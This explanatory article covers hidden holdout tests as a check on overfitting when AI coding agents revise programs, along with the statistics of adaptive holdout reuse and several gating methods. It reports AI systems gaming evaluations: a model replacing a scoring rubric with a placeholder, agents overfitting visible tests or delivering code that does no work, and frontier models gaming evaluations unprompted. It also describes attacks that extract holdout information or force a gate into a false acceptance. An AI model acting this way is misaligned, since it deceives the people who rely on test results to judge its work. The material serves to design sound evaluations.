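# Hidden holdout tests as a check on overfitting when AI models repeatedly revise software

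## What visible tests and holdouts can tell you about a revised program

Holdout testing checks whether a program that an AI model has revised many times has improved, or only fits the tests that guided the revisions. The tester splits the tests into two groups, gives the model one group to use while revising, and keeps the other hidden. The tester then runs the hidden tests on both the old and new versions. If the new version does better, the improvement is probably real, because the hidden tests did not guide the revisions.

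A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write code, run tests, read the failures and edit again, often for hours. It can produce more code than anyone will read, so a passing test suite is most of the evidence a person has that the program works. Hidden holdout tests are needed because the model chose its edits by their effect on the visible tests, which makes passing those tests weaker evidence than it looks.

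### The revision loop

Suppose a program reads dates from invoices and rewrites them in one standard form. Its specification, the written statement of what it must do, covers every date format that a company's suppliers use. A *fixture* is one fixed test case, made up of an input or starting state and the expected result. For example, a fixture could pair the input "3 March 2026" with the expected output "2026-03-03". *Visible tests* are tests whose content or results guide the revisions. A *holdout* is a set of tests that the tester keeps from whoever or whatever revises the program and uses only to judge the revisions.

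The *revision loop* then runs like this:

1. The model receives the specification, the current program and the visible tests.
2. It edits the program.
3. A test runner executes the visible tests on the edited program.
4. The model reads which fixtures failed, and usually how.
5. It makes its next edit, and the loop continues until every visible test passes or the budget runs out.

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, describes a loop of this kind. A coding agent called PromptSmith revises the prompt of another agent, such as one that handles customer support. PromptSmith runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause, makes the smallest edit that addresses the largest group, and runs the tests again. It repeats this for at most six rounds. The hidden tests are stored in a volume that PromptSmith's container cannot access.

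The thing being revised is often a *harness* rather than an ordinary program. A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model that make it an agent. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models revised their own harnesses while the models stayed fixed. One edit told the agent to create the required output file early and improve it afterwards. The thing being revised can also be a machine-learning model. In one task of *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), an engineering benchmark, an agent trains a small language model on chess tactics.

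A program *overfits to visible tests* when its gains on those tests do not carry over to other cases the specification covers. The invoice program, for example, might acquire a special rule for each date format in the visible fixtures but no general way to read dates. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the goal the score is meant to represent. A lookup table from each visible input to its expected output is an example of both.

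Some reward hacking would get past a holdout, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code from 1 to 5 while a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. The second model replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The test code could no longer read the ratings, so it silently recorded a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be near the human average. Hidden cases scored by the same test code would probably have shown the same false gain.

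### The split that machine learning already had

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before language models wrote code. A model fits its parameters to training data, so its score on that data overstates how well it will perform on new data. The textbook remedy is to divide the data at random, fit the model on one part, and use the other part, called the holdout or test set, once to estimate performance on new data. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) sets out this procedure step by step. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the estimate is valid because the model is independent of the holdout. Researchers who want to choose among several fitted models compare them on a third part, the validation set, and save the test set until they have chosen.

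*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates benchmarks to the late 1950s. It describes how practitioners put test sets online for everyone to use, even though statistical theory called for locking them away.

Teams that revise software with AI have adopted machine learning's split between training and evaluation data. *AskALCF* (2026), on a support system for supercomputer users, describes this explicitly. The team used 98 expert-labelled conversation turns for training and 52 for evaluation, but "training" meant revising the software and prompts while leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

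Papers use "validation" for both visible and held-out tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the visible tests that the agent works against. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "validation split" for the held-out tasks that decide whether an edit to a harness is accepted. A validation score of 95% can therefore come from tests the model was editing against or from tests it never saw. Visible tests are also called "development", "provided", "public" and "held-in" tests.

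### The gap and the before-and-after change

Suppose the invoice program has 100 visible fixtures and 100 hidden ones, and a model spends an afternoon revising it.

| Fixtures passed, of 100 | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Holdout | 58 | 61 | +3 |
| Visible-holdout gap, in points | 2 | 29 | +27 |

The *visible-holdout gap* is a version's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the holdout. For the new version, it is 90 − 61 = 29 points. The *before-and-after holdout comparison* runs the same holdout on both versions and subtracts the old pass rate from the new one, which here gives 61 − 58 = 3 points. Between versions, the gap grows by the visible gain minus the holdout gain, which is 30 − 3 = 27 points.

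The gap and the holdout gain measure different things. The visible score, 90 of 100, overstates performance on the holdout by the size of the gap, 29 points. Whether the afternoon's work was worth keeping depends on the 3-point gain on the holdout. Had the holdout score risen from 58 to 80, the gap would still have grown, from 2 points to 10, but the revision would have been a large success. A revision that broke 29 visible fixtures and changed nothing on the holdout would close the gap completely without improving the program.

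Visible and hidden scores also diverge in real runs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents revised a program that analyses recordings of Quran recitation, and each version received an error score, where lower is better. One run with the agent Codex ended at 0.0082 on the visible recordings and 0.0793 on the hidden ones. A run with Claude ended at 0.0441 and 0.0796. The gap was about twice as large in the Codex run, but the two programs did about equally well on the hidden recordings.

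Another advantage of the before-and-after comparison is that both versions run on the same fixtures, so a holdout that is harder than the visible tests does not by itself produce a spurious gain or loss. But the comparison is noisy. A net gain of 3 could mean that three fixtures newly pass and none newly fail, or that twenty newly pass and seventeen newly fail, which would be a very different revision. Checking the individual fixtures as well as the totals distinguishes these cases. Even the first case is weak evidence, because if each of the three results had been equally likely to flip in either direction, all three would go the right way one time in eight.

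### Four combinations

In the table below, "flat" includes a fall.

| Visible tests | Holdout | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | An improvement that carries over to unseen cases, unless the hidden tests have leaked or the scoring is broken |
| Up | Flat | Overfitting, a repair too narrow for the holdout to register, or a holdout too small to show the gain |
| Flat | Up | A repair of something the visible tests do not cover, or chance |
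| Flat | Flat | No useful effect, an effect that neither set covers, or repairs and breakages that cancel out |

Wahi's system raises a warning in the case shown in the second row, whenever the visible pass rate rises from one round to the next and the holdout pass rate does not. Picking the version with the best visible score does not guarantee a gain on the holdout. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes five benchmark tasks in which coding agents tried to improve a working agent. The benchmark kept the version that scored highest on the visible cases, but only 13 of the 25 runs beat the starting agent on the held-out cases.

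Wahi also reports a revision that raised both pass rates. On a suite with 81 visible cases and 19 held out, one round of revision raised the visible pass rate by 11.1 points and the holdout pass rate by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalization. It is encouraging, but the holdout gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. In Wahi's holdouts of only four to eight cases, a single case was worth 12 to 25 points, enough to decide whether the result counted as "up" or "flat".

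### Why a holdout score may be low

A program may score 90 on the visible tests and 61 on the holdout because it was tuned to the visible tests, because it is unfinished, or because the hidden tests are harder. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove overfitting.

A program can pass every visible test and fail hidden ones even if it was never revised. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models wrote code and revised it when visible functional or security tests failed. With one model on one benchmark, all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so none were revised, yet five failed hidden tests. Revising against test results cannot explain those five failures. Depending on the method used in the study, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden evaluation. One program for checking web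 addresses passed every visible test but failed on deep subdomains and encoded delimiters. More rounds would not have helped, because the models revised code only when a visible test failed.

Hidden tests are often harder than visible ones because people design them to be different. Splitting the data at random makes the two sets equally hard on average, but writing the hidden tests separately does not ensure this. When Wang and colleagues asked for a new agent, each task came with two visible cases and six held-out ones. The held-out cases also tested requirements that were in the written brief but not in the visible cases. Runs that scored 90 or more on the visible cases delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. Wang and colleagues found overfitting in these runs, but they also found code that looked complete and did no work when run, and we can't tell from the held-out average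 alone how much each problem lowered the scores.

Cole and colleagues measured an average gap of 18 points between visible and hidden scores in *OWE-Bench*, where the hidden cases may resemble the provided ones or deliberately differ from them. Part of such a gap may come from the changed conditions. One way to estimate that part is to run a fixed reference program, not tuned to the visible cases, on both sets. If it lost 10 points on the hidden cases, difficulty alone could account for much of an agent's 18-point gap. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, arguing that their hidden tests add no new requirement, but an incomplete program would also show a gap, even without reward hacking.

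In the invoice example, the old version is a rough reference. The gap between its visible and holdout scores was only 2 points, so the holdout cannot have been much harder for that version, and difficulty is a poor explanation for the new version's 29-point gap. The remaining explanations are that the new version was tuned to the visible tests or that work on it is unfinished. A tester could distinguish these by writing new fixtures with different dates in the formats the visible tests already cover. If the new version fails these, it has been fitted to particular fixtures. If it passes, it reads those formats properly, and its holdout failures probably come from formats nobody has dealt with yet.

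### Measuring, gating and feedback

How much a holdout score is worth also depends on what people do with it.

The safest way to use a holdout is to measure once, after the revisions end. The tester runs it on the old and new versions and doesn't feed any results back into the revision loop. In the Quran recitation study, only the experimenters, not the agent, scored the final program on the hidden recordings.

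A *gate* is a rule that accepts or rejects a revision according to its test results. Zhang and colleagues count how many more tasks a candidate harness passes than the current one, on the visible tasks (Δ_in) and on the holdout (Δ_ho). They accept the candidate only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

The rule blocks revisions that measurably lower the holdout score, but it does not require a gain there. It would accept the invoice revision, with +30 on visible tasks and +3 on hidden ones. It would reject an edit that gained ten visible tasks and lost one hidden task, even though the total rises. But it would also accept an edit with +30 on visible tasks and 0 on hidden ones, which is the pattern that triggers Wahi's alarm.

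A gate keeps the content of the hidden tests from the model, but the holdout results still determine which versions are kept. After many rounds, the remaining version has been selected partly for its score on that holdout, so the score is no longer a neutral estimate. The tester therefore needs a *final test set*, a further holdout that is run once at the end and never used for feedback or as a gate. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) follows this plan, using one split only to review changes to the harness and measuring final accuracy on an untouched test set.

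Feedback exposes a holdout the most, because the results return to whoever makes the next edit. Rehan keeps hidden tests hidden when the purpose is to measure the method, but in production any hidden test that fails joins the visible ones, and PromptSmith revises the prompt again. That is a sensible way to repair a known fault, but the next measurement then needs new hidden tests to replace the ones made visible. Wahi's system reveals much less. After each round, the program that runs the loop records only the holdout's overall pass rate, and the models that diagnose failures and write edits never see a hidden case.

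Gates and feedback both involve *adaptive reuse*, in which a tester uses one holdout repeatedly and earlier results influence what the tester runs on it next. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) says that a holdout becomes part of the search when researchers keep consulting it and revising their method to suit it.

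## Why a holdout loses force when its results guide later revisions

Adaptive reuse weakens a holdout, and statistical theory gives a fairly exact account of how much is lost.

### One version, tested once

Let p be the invoice program's true pass rate, meaning the share of all the invoices that matter on which it gives the right date. The tester cannot observe p. Instead the tester draws n hidden fixtures at random and observes p̂, the share of them that pass. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages, limits the probability that p̂ misses p by more than ε:

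P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), the largest error to expect with 95% confidence. For 200 fixtures, ε is about 0.096, so a version that passes 61% of them has a true pass rate between 51% and 71% at that confidence level.

The bound holds for any program, however the model wrote it, provided that the fixtures are independent random draws from the cases that matter and the version being tested was chosen without any information about the draw.

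The error bound doubles to 0.192 for a before-and-after comparison, because each fixture contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the two versions, a range twice as wide as for a single version. This bound is often pessimistic, since the real error in the difference is much smaller when the two versions agree on nearly every fixture.

### Many versions, all fixed in advance

Now suppose the tester has k versions. The probability that at least one score is off by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Combining it with Hoeffding's bound, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, do for machine-learning competitions, gives

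P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

With 200 fixtures, the 95% error bound rises from 0.096 for one version to 0.144 for 100 versions. It reaches only 0.180 for 10,000 versions, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of versions.

The bound also holds when the tester picks the version with the highest score. Suppose 100 versions all had a true pass rate of 60%, and their results were independent. The best of them would score about 69% on average, purely by luck. Because the bound covers all 100 scores at once, the winner's score is still within 14.4 points of its true pass rate, with 95% confidence. But all 100 versions must be settled before the first result comes back.

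### The majority-vote attack

Hoeffding's bound applies to a program chosen independently of the randomly drawn fixtures. With adaptive reuse, a reviser who has seen earlier scores can look for a program that happens to suit the particular fixtures drawn. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that this problem arises even if the test set stays hidden and no test example enters the training data.

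Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how large the damage can be, and it also applies to the invoice program. Some suppliers write dates such as 03/04/2026, which may mean 3 April or 4 March. Suppose the holdout consists of 1,000 such invoices, each reading is right half the time, and nothing on an invoice shows which is correct. Then every program has a true accuracy of 50%. The reviser never sees these invoices and learns only the scores.

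1. The reviser writes k programs. Each picks a reading by scrambling the invoice number in its own arbitrary way, so its choices amount to coin flips.
2. The tester runs every program on the holdout and reports its score.
3. The reviser reverses each program that scored below half, so that it always picks the other reading. A program that scored 48% now scores 52%.
4. The final program runs all k programs on an invoice and takes the majority reading.

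The reversal in the third step comes from the code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the low scorers instead, so it has about half as many votes and takes about twice as many submissions to get the same effect.

A short calculation gives the final program's apparent accuracy. A coin-flipping program's score misses one half by 1/√(2πn) on average, which is 1.26 points for n = 1,000. After the reversals every miss is in the right direction, so on any one hidden fixture each program is right with probability of about 1/2 + 1/√(2πn). Count a right vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. The average vote is then √(2/(πn)), with a standard deviation close to 1. The sum of k votes has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of about √k. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the probability that the majority is right:

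apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,000 fixtures, the apparent accuracy is about 60% after 100 queries and 79% after 1,000, but the final program's accuracy on new invoices is still 50%.

With 95% confidence, all of the first 1,000 scores were within 7.3 points of the truth. The union bound applies to them because the reviser could have written all those programs in advance. But the score of the program built from those results is off by 29 points, so a single step that depends on earlier results is enough to break the guarantee. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found the same pattern in the strongest possible attacks of this kind, in which every query can be fixed beforehand and only the final answer uses the replies.

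Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000, which served as a final test set. The competition platform Kaggle rounded public scores to five decimal places, but this did not prevent the attack, which tolerates errors of up to 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 labels.

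Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, report that with k queries to a holdout of n examples, the error grows like √(log k / n) if the queries are fixed and like √(k/n) if they are adaptive. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 at the same accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many fixtures if the versions are fixed in advance, and about 100 times as many in the worst adaptive case.

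### How much a reply gives away

The attack never used the exact scores, only whether each was above or below half. A gate that accepts or rejects each version against a fixed pass mark of 50% would have supplied everything the reviser needed. (A gate that demands an improvement on the current best gives away less, since coin-flipping programs soon stop beating the record.)

In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues show that, whatever form the replies take, if all of them so far fit into b bits, the reviser can have received at most 2^b different sets of replies, and so can produce at most 2^b different next versions. The tester can apply the union bound to all of these versions, including those the reviser never writes. The model's own random choices do not add to the count if they are independent of the holdout, nor do results on visible tests if the tester drew those fixtures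 separately.

For a holdout of 200 fixtures, the counting argument gives these 95% error bounds for a single version, in percentage points:

| Reply after each version | Possible replies | Second version | Tenth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Accept or reject | 2 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| Number of fixtures passed | 201 | 15.0 | 35.9 |
| Pass or fail for each named fixture | 2^200 | 59.6 | No guarantee |

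These are upper limits, and most loops will stay well below them. For accept-or-reject replies, though, the limit is not unrealistically high. With 1,000 fixtures and 100 one-bit replies, the counting bound on the error is about 19 points, and the majority-vote attack produces an error of 10 points.

Exact scores are more useful to an attacker than single bits. Feldman and colleagues note that with exact scores, about n/log n well-chosen queries, fewer than the number of questions, are enough to reconstruct all n answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. The final program then scores 100%. If the tester reports a verdict for each named fixture, one query is enough, because the reviser can reverse every answer marked wrong.

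Many test suites report something in between, such as a pass rate for each category of test. Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks that score several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set only needs to grow like log k to track the best score. When the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the test set must grow like √k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with random rules that sent each question to one of two models, followed by a majority vote. In one condition, the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Showing these scores raised the typical bad-case gap between reused and held-out questions from 4.1 to 8.4 points. The share of trials in which the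 attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones rose from 49% to 95%. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development.

Software tests are somewhat harder to overfit than yes-or-no questions, because learning that an output was wrong may still leave the reviser with many candidates for the right one. For n questions, each with m equally likely answers, Acharya and Suresh showed that k queries can inflate the score by at most about √(k/(mn)) while k is small, leaving out logarithmic factors. With ten times as many plausible answers, the reviser would therefore need ten times as many queries to get the same false gain.

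Prior knowledge removes part of that protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels, starting from a model that was already right about 75% of the time. Their best attack considered only the few labels that the model rated most likely for each image. It overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 queries, compared with about 10 points under the formula for 50,000 yes-or-no questions. For a program under revision, the number of fixtures still in doubt therefore matters more than the size of the holdout. The invoice program may have hundreds of hidden fixtures that any competent version passes, and a few dozen ambiguous ones with two plausible readings.

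### What theory guarantees for adaptive queries

Theorists state the problem in terms of *statistical queries*, which are requests for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1 over all cases that matter. A version's true pass rate is one such average. The problem is to find how many hidden cases are needed to answer k queries, each within an error α.

For k queries fixed in advance, a holdout with a number of cases proportional to log k / α² is enough to answer each to within α. For adaptive queries answered with plain averages, the number of cases needed can grow in proportion to k, which is no better than drawing a fresh holdout for every version. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015, first circulated in 2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved that if the tester adds a suitable amount of random noise to each score, the number needed for a given accuracy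 grows only like √k. The noise makes each score nearly insensitive to any one hidden case, so the scores reveal little about the peculiarities of the sample. A slower method can answer almost exponentially many queries, but its running time grows with the number of distinct cases that could occur, which is enormous for programs with long inputs.

They also proved a bound that depends on the number of *rounds*, which are batches of queries where later batches use the results of earlier ones. For r rounds, a number of cases proportional to r log k / α² is enough. A loop that tries twenty candidates at a time, five times, makes 100 queries but has only five rounds. Returning results in batches therefore requires fewer cases than returning them one at a time. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) builds on this with a method for calculating an upper limit on the number of rounds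 from an analyst's code before it runs.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient method can give accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries from n cases. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which most cryptography depends. Its attacker uses a fingerprinting code, a scheme invented to trace pirated films and software through their watermarks. If the tester accurately answers about n² queries built from such a code, the answers reveal one hidden case. The attacker then excludes that case and repeats the process until almost the whole holdout is known, and can then easily construct a query that the tester will get badly wrong.

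*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n² queries, which matches what the noise method can handle. It also showed that when each case has enough separate attributes, the limit holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power.

Most revision loops make far fewer than n² queries, which is 40,000 for a holdout of 200 cases. The accuracy of the answers is a tighter constraint. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* that about √k/α + 1/α² cases are enough to answer k adaptive queries with error α, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier methods needed √k/α². The new result nearly matches the known lower bound, and the proof was verified with the Lean proof checker. A single query already needs roughly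 1/α² cases, so adaptive reuse adds little to the required holdout size until k reaches about 1/α², which is 100 queries for an error of 10 points and 400 for an error of 5.

That favorable result applies to a tester who uses their method, and the factors it leaves out can be large for a holdout of realistic size. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out the best constants they could for the earlier noise methods. Even so, the data set and the number of rounds both had to be large before the guarantees beat simply splitting the data into pieces and using a fresh piece each round. A team with 200 hidden fixtures can learn from the theory how fast the risk of overfitting grows, but probably can't use it to certify a particular score after 100 revisions.

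### Which assumptions a coding agent meets

A revision loop fits parts of this theory well. A pass rate is an average of values between 0 and 1, and later versions depend on earlier results whenever a gate or feedback uses the holdout. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a language model that searches for programs as the theory's adaptive analyst, whose overfitting ends up in the code. In the paper's experiments, frontier models gamed the evaluation even though no prompt gave them the role of attacker.

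Most coding agents, however, differ greatly from the worst-case analyst in the lower-bound proofs, who knows the true distribution of cases and asks questions designed to expose the sample. When an agent repairs a date parser, most of its changes have a reason behind them, and that reason usually applies to unseen invoices too. Studies of heavily reused benchmarks have found that most gains carry over to new test sets, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes, so overfitting in practice is often milder than the theory permits.

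Independent random sampling is harder for a software team to claim, because people write fixtures to cover a feature or to stop an old bug from returning, and they often write several variants of the same idea. Suppose the 200 hidden fixtures come from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and each supplier's ten always pass or fail together. The holdout then contains at most 20 independent observations, and Hoeffding's 95% error bound rises from 9.6 points to 30. If someone also picked the suppliers by hand, the bound no longer limits how far the score can be from the pass rate on the full range of invoices.

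Splitting an existing pool of fixtures at random restores part of the guarantee. Hoeffding's bound also covers random draws from a finite pool, so the holdout score gives a sound estimate of the pass rate over the whole pool. That is enough to catch a program fitted to the visible half. It doesn't show how the program will do on invoices unlike any in the pool. Fixtures drawn at random from last year's real invoices would give better evidence of that.

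The counting argument holds even when the test fixtures are not sampled independently. Dwork and colleagues' proof requires only some limit on the chance that the holdout gives a misleading result for a version fixed beforehand, and each extra bit of feedback at most doubles that chance. A team with hand-written hidden tests therefore still has a reason to keep its feedback short.

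## Rules that let one holdout check many revisions

A tester can reuse a holdout by limiting what the reviser learns from it. Some rules make the scores less precise or have the tester report them only occasionally. Under others, the tester answers only "accept" or "reject" and requires stronger evidence as the answers accumulate. Each rule comes with a proof, but to follow it the tester must use a larger holdout, accept fewer revisions, give vaguer answers or supply new fixtures.

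### Checking whether the visible score can be trusted

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that consults the holdout about every version but usually returns a number the reviser already has. They describe it for a training set and a holdout. In a revision loop, the visible tests take the place of the training set. The tester picks a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget, say five. For each version, Thresholdout does the following:

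1. It computes the pass rate on the visible tests and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two pass rates differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the visible pass rate unchanged.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout pass rate with random noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. Once the budget is empty, it stops answering.

If the invoice program passes 62% of the visible tests and 60% of the holdout, the reply will probably be 62%. If it passes 90% of the visible tests and 61% of the holdout, the reply will be near 61%, and four units will remain.

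In the first case, the reviser learns only that the two scores are close. In the second, the noise hides how much any single fixture contributed. A holdout of size n can therefore check a number of versions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number caught overfitting grows more slowly than n².

The proof assumes that the hidden cases are independent random draws and that the reviser gets information about them only through the algorithm. It assumes nothing about the visible tests, because it treats the visible score as a guess to be checked. But a poor guess uses up the budget faster. If the hidden tests are 10 points harder than the visible ones, the gap between the two scores will exceed a 4-point threshold for nearly every version, and the budget will be used up on versions that are not overfitted.

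Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the strongest into a classifier. With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, prevented this. When 20 of the attributes did correlate with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

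A small holdout makes the method much less useful. With 200 visible and 200 hidden fixtures, a program whose true pass rate is 60% on both would show a difference of more than 4 points about 40% of the time by chance. The tester would need a much wider threshold, and would then miss moderate overfitting. The constants in the proof require far more data, about 6.9 million hidden cases to answer 100 queries to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of five. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use, and chose looser ones for their experiment.

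Rogers and colleagues developed Guess and Check, a more efficient relative of Thresholdout. For each query, the user supplies an estimated score, obtained by any method, and a margin of error. The algorithm checks the estimate against the holdout and releases it if it is right to within that margin. Otherwise, the algorithm releases a rounded holdout score and checks later guesses more strictly, because the reply has leaked information. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat simply splitting the data when there were at least about 2,000 cases. In one run with 30,000 cases, only four of 40,000 checks failed. The method suits large data sets where guesses are rarely wrong, but a 200-fixture holdout is only about a tenth of the size it needed to beat splitting.

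### Reporting only new records

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. The tester publishes a new version's score only if it beats the best score on the leaderboard by more than a fixed step, such as 5 points. The tester rounds the published score to the nearest multiple of that step and adds no noise. If the leaderboard shows 60%, it stays at 60% whether the next version scores 63% or 20%.

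The Ladder works because its leaderboard can only rise, in steps of 5 points, which limits the number of possible score histories. Over 100 versions there are about 3 × 10²² possible histories, compared with about 10²³⁰ for exact pass rates on 200 fixtures. The counting argument gives a 95% error bound of 37 points for the next version with the Ladder, but no guarantee with exact scores.

Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n holdout examples, the gap between the published record and the true best score shrinks like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is slower than the 1/√n rate for versions fixed in advance. The Ladder also hides small improvements, so a team making real repairs worth 2 points each would see no change on the leaderboard until the third repair.

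### Counting the decisions a gate could make

A gate can withhold scores altogether and reply only "accept" or "reject". If H is the number of possible histories of replies, the 95% error bound for the version that comes out of them is

ε = √(ln(40H) / 2n)

After 100 decisions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, and with 200 fixtures the bound is about 43 points. A holdout score of 61% would then be almost no guide to the true pass rate.

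The bound improves a great deal if the gate rarely accepts. Suppose the tester decides beforehand to accept at most five of the 100 revisions. The number of histories is then the number of ways to place up to five acceptances among 100 decisions:

C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) = 79,375,496

That lowers the bound to about 23 points. Dwork and colleagues prove the general result for an algorithm they call SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout and stops once it has given the rarer answer a fixed number of times.

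A bound of 23 points is still wide, and it applies to a single version's pass rate. The Hoeffding bound for the difference between two versions is twice as wide, at 47 points. Three methods from 2026 improve on this. Two keep the counting but measure the difference more efficiently, and the third avoids reuse.

### Stricter tests after each acceptance

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the counting argument to build a gate called REUSE. They assume that the holdout is a random sample of the tasks that matter, independent of everything that shaped the search at the start. They also assume that the holdout then influences the reviser only through the gate's decisions. The reviser may otherwise use any model and any amount of visible data.

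In each round the reviser proposes K candidates. The gate compares each one with the current version on the same fixtures and ignores the fixtures on which both pass or both fail. Suppose M fixtures remain and the candidate wins n₊ of them. If the candidate were no better than the current version, it would win each with probability of at most one half. The chance of a result this good would then be at most

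P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊),

the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. The gate accepts only if this probability is very small. The limit depends on the round t and the number p of revisions already accepted. Each comparison receives an error allowance of

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where α is the chance of error the tester will tolerate over the whole run, typically 5%. The term C(t−1, p) · K^p counts the histories that could have led to this point, and one more factor of K covers the candidates competing in the current round. The remaining terms divide α among rounds and acceptances so that the total never exceeds it. Half of each allowance goes to the test. The other half goes to a lower bound on the size of the improvement, which the tester records but does not show the reviser.

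With probability at least 1 − α, every revision accepted during the run is a real improvement. For the invoice program with one candidate per round, a first revision passes if it repairs eight hidden fixtures and breaks none. In round 50, after three acceptances, a revision that breaks none would have to repair 36, or 18% of a 200-fixture holdout. A revision that repairs only three fixtures can never pass.

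Some of this severity is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a related family of gates, a reviser who sees only the decisions can eventually force a false acceptance if the required evidence grows too slowly. The reviser attaches an irrelevant change to a small real improvement, and sizes the improvement so that the gate accepts only when the irrelevant change suits the hidden cases. After many acceptances, the reviser applies all those irrelevant changes again in one revision, which passes despite having no real value. This closely resembles the majority-vote attack, but uses accept-or-reject replies. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not cover every pass-or-fail gate.

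The experiments involved a machine-learning program that predicts forest type from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each gate 30 times and judged every accepted change on 50,000 further cases. They called an acceptance false if accuracy on those cases did not rise. These are results with a 2,000-case holdout:

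| Gate | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | Final gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 |
| 5% significance test each time | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false acceptances and gained as much as the best alternative. But the third gate also made no false acceptances, even though it ignores adaptive reuse, so the experiment does not show that counting histories prevented any errors. REUSE probably outperformed that gate because it consulted the holdout so rarely. Its reviser first improved a draft on 20,000 development cases and submitted it only after a clear gain there. In ten further runs, this led to about four holdout tests per 200-round run. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE consult the holdout every round, it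 accepted only one revision per run, about as few as the third gate.

The simple gate's many false acceptances also did little harm. Its final program was as good as REUSE's, and the reused holdout overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points. The worst false acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. With 2,000 cases and a reviser that wasn't trying to exploit the holdout, there was far less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

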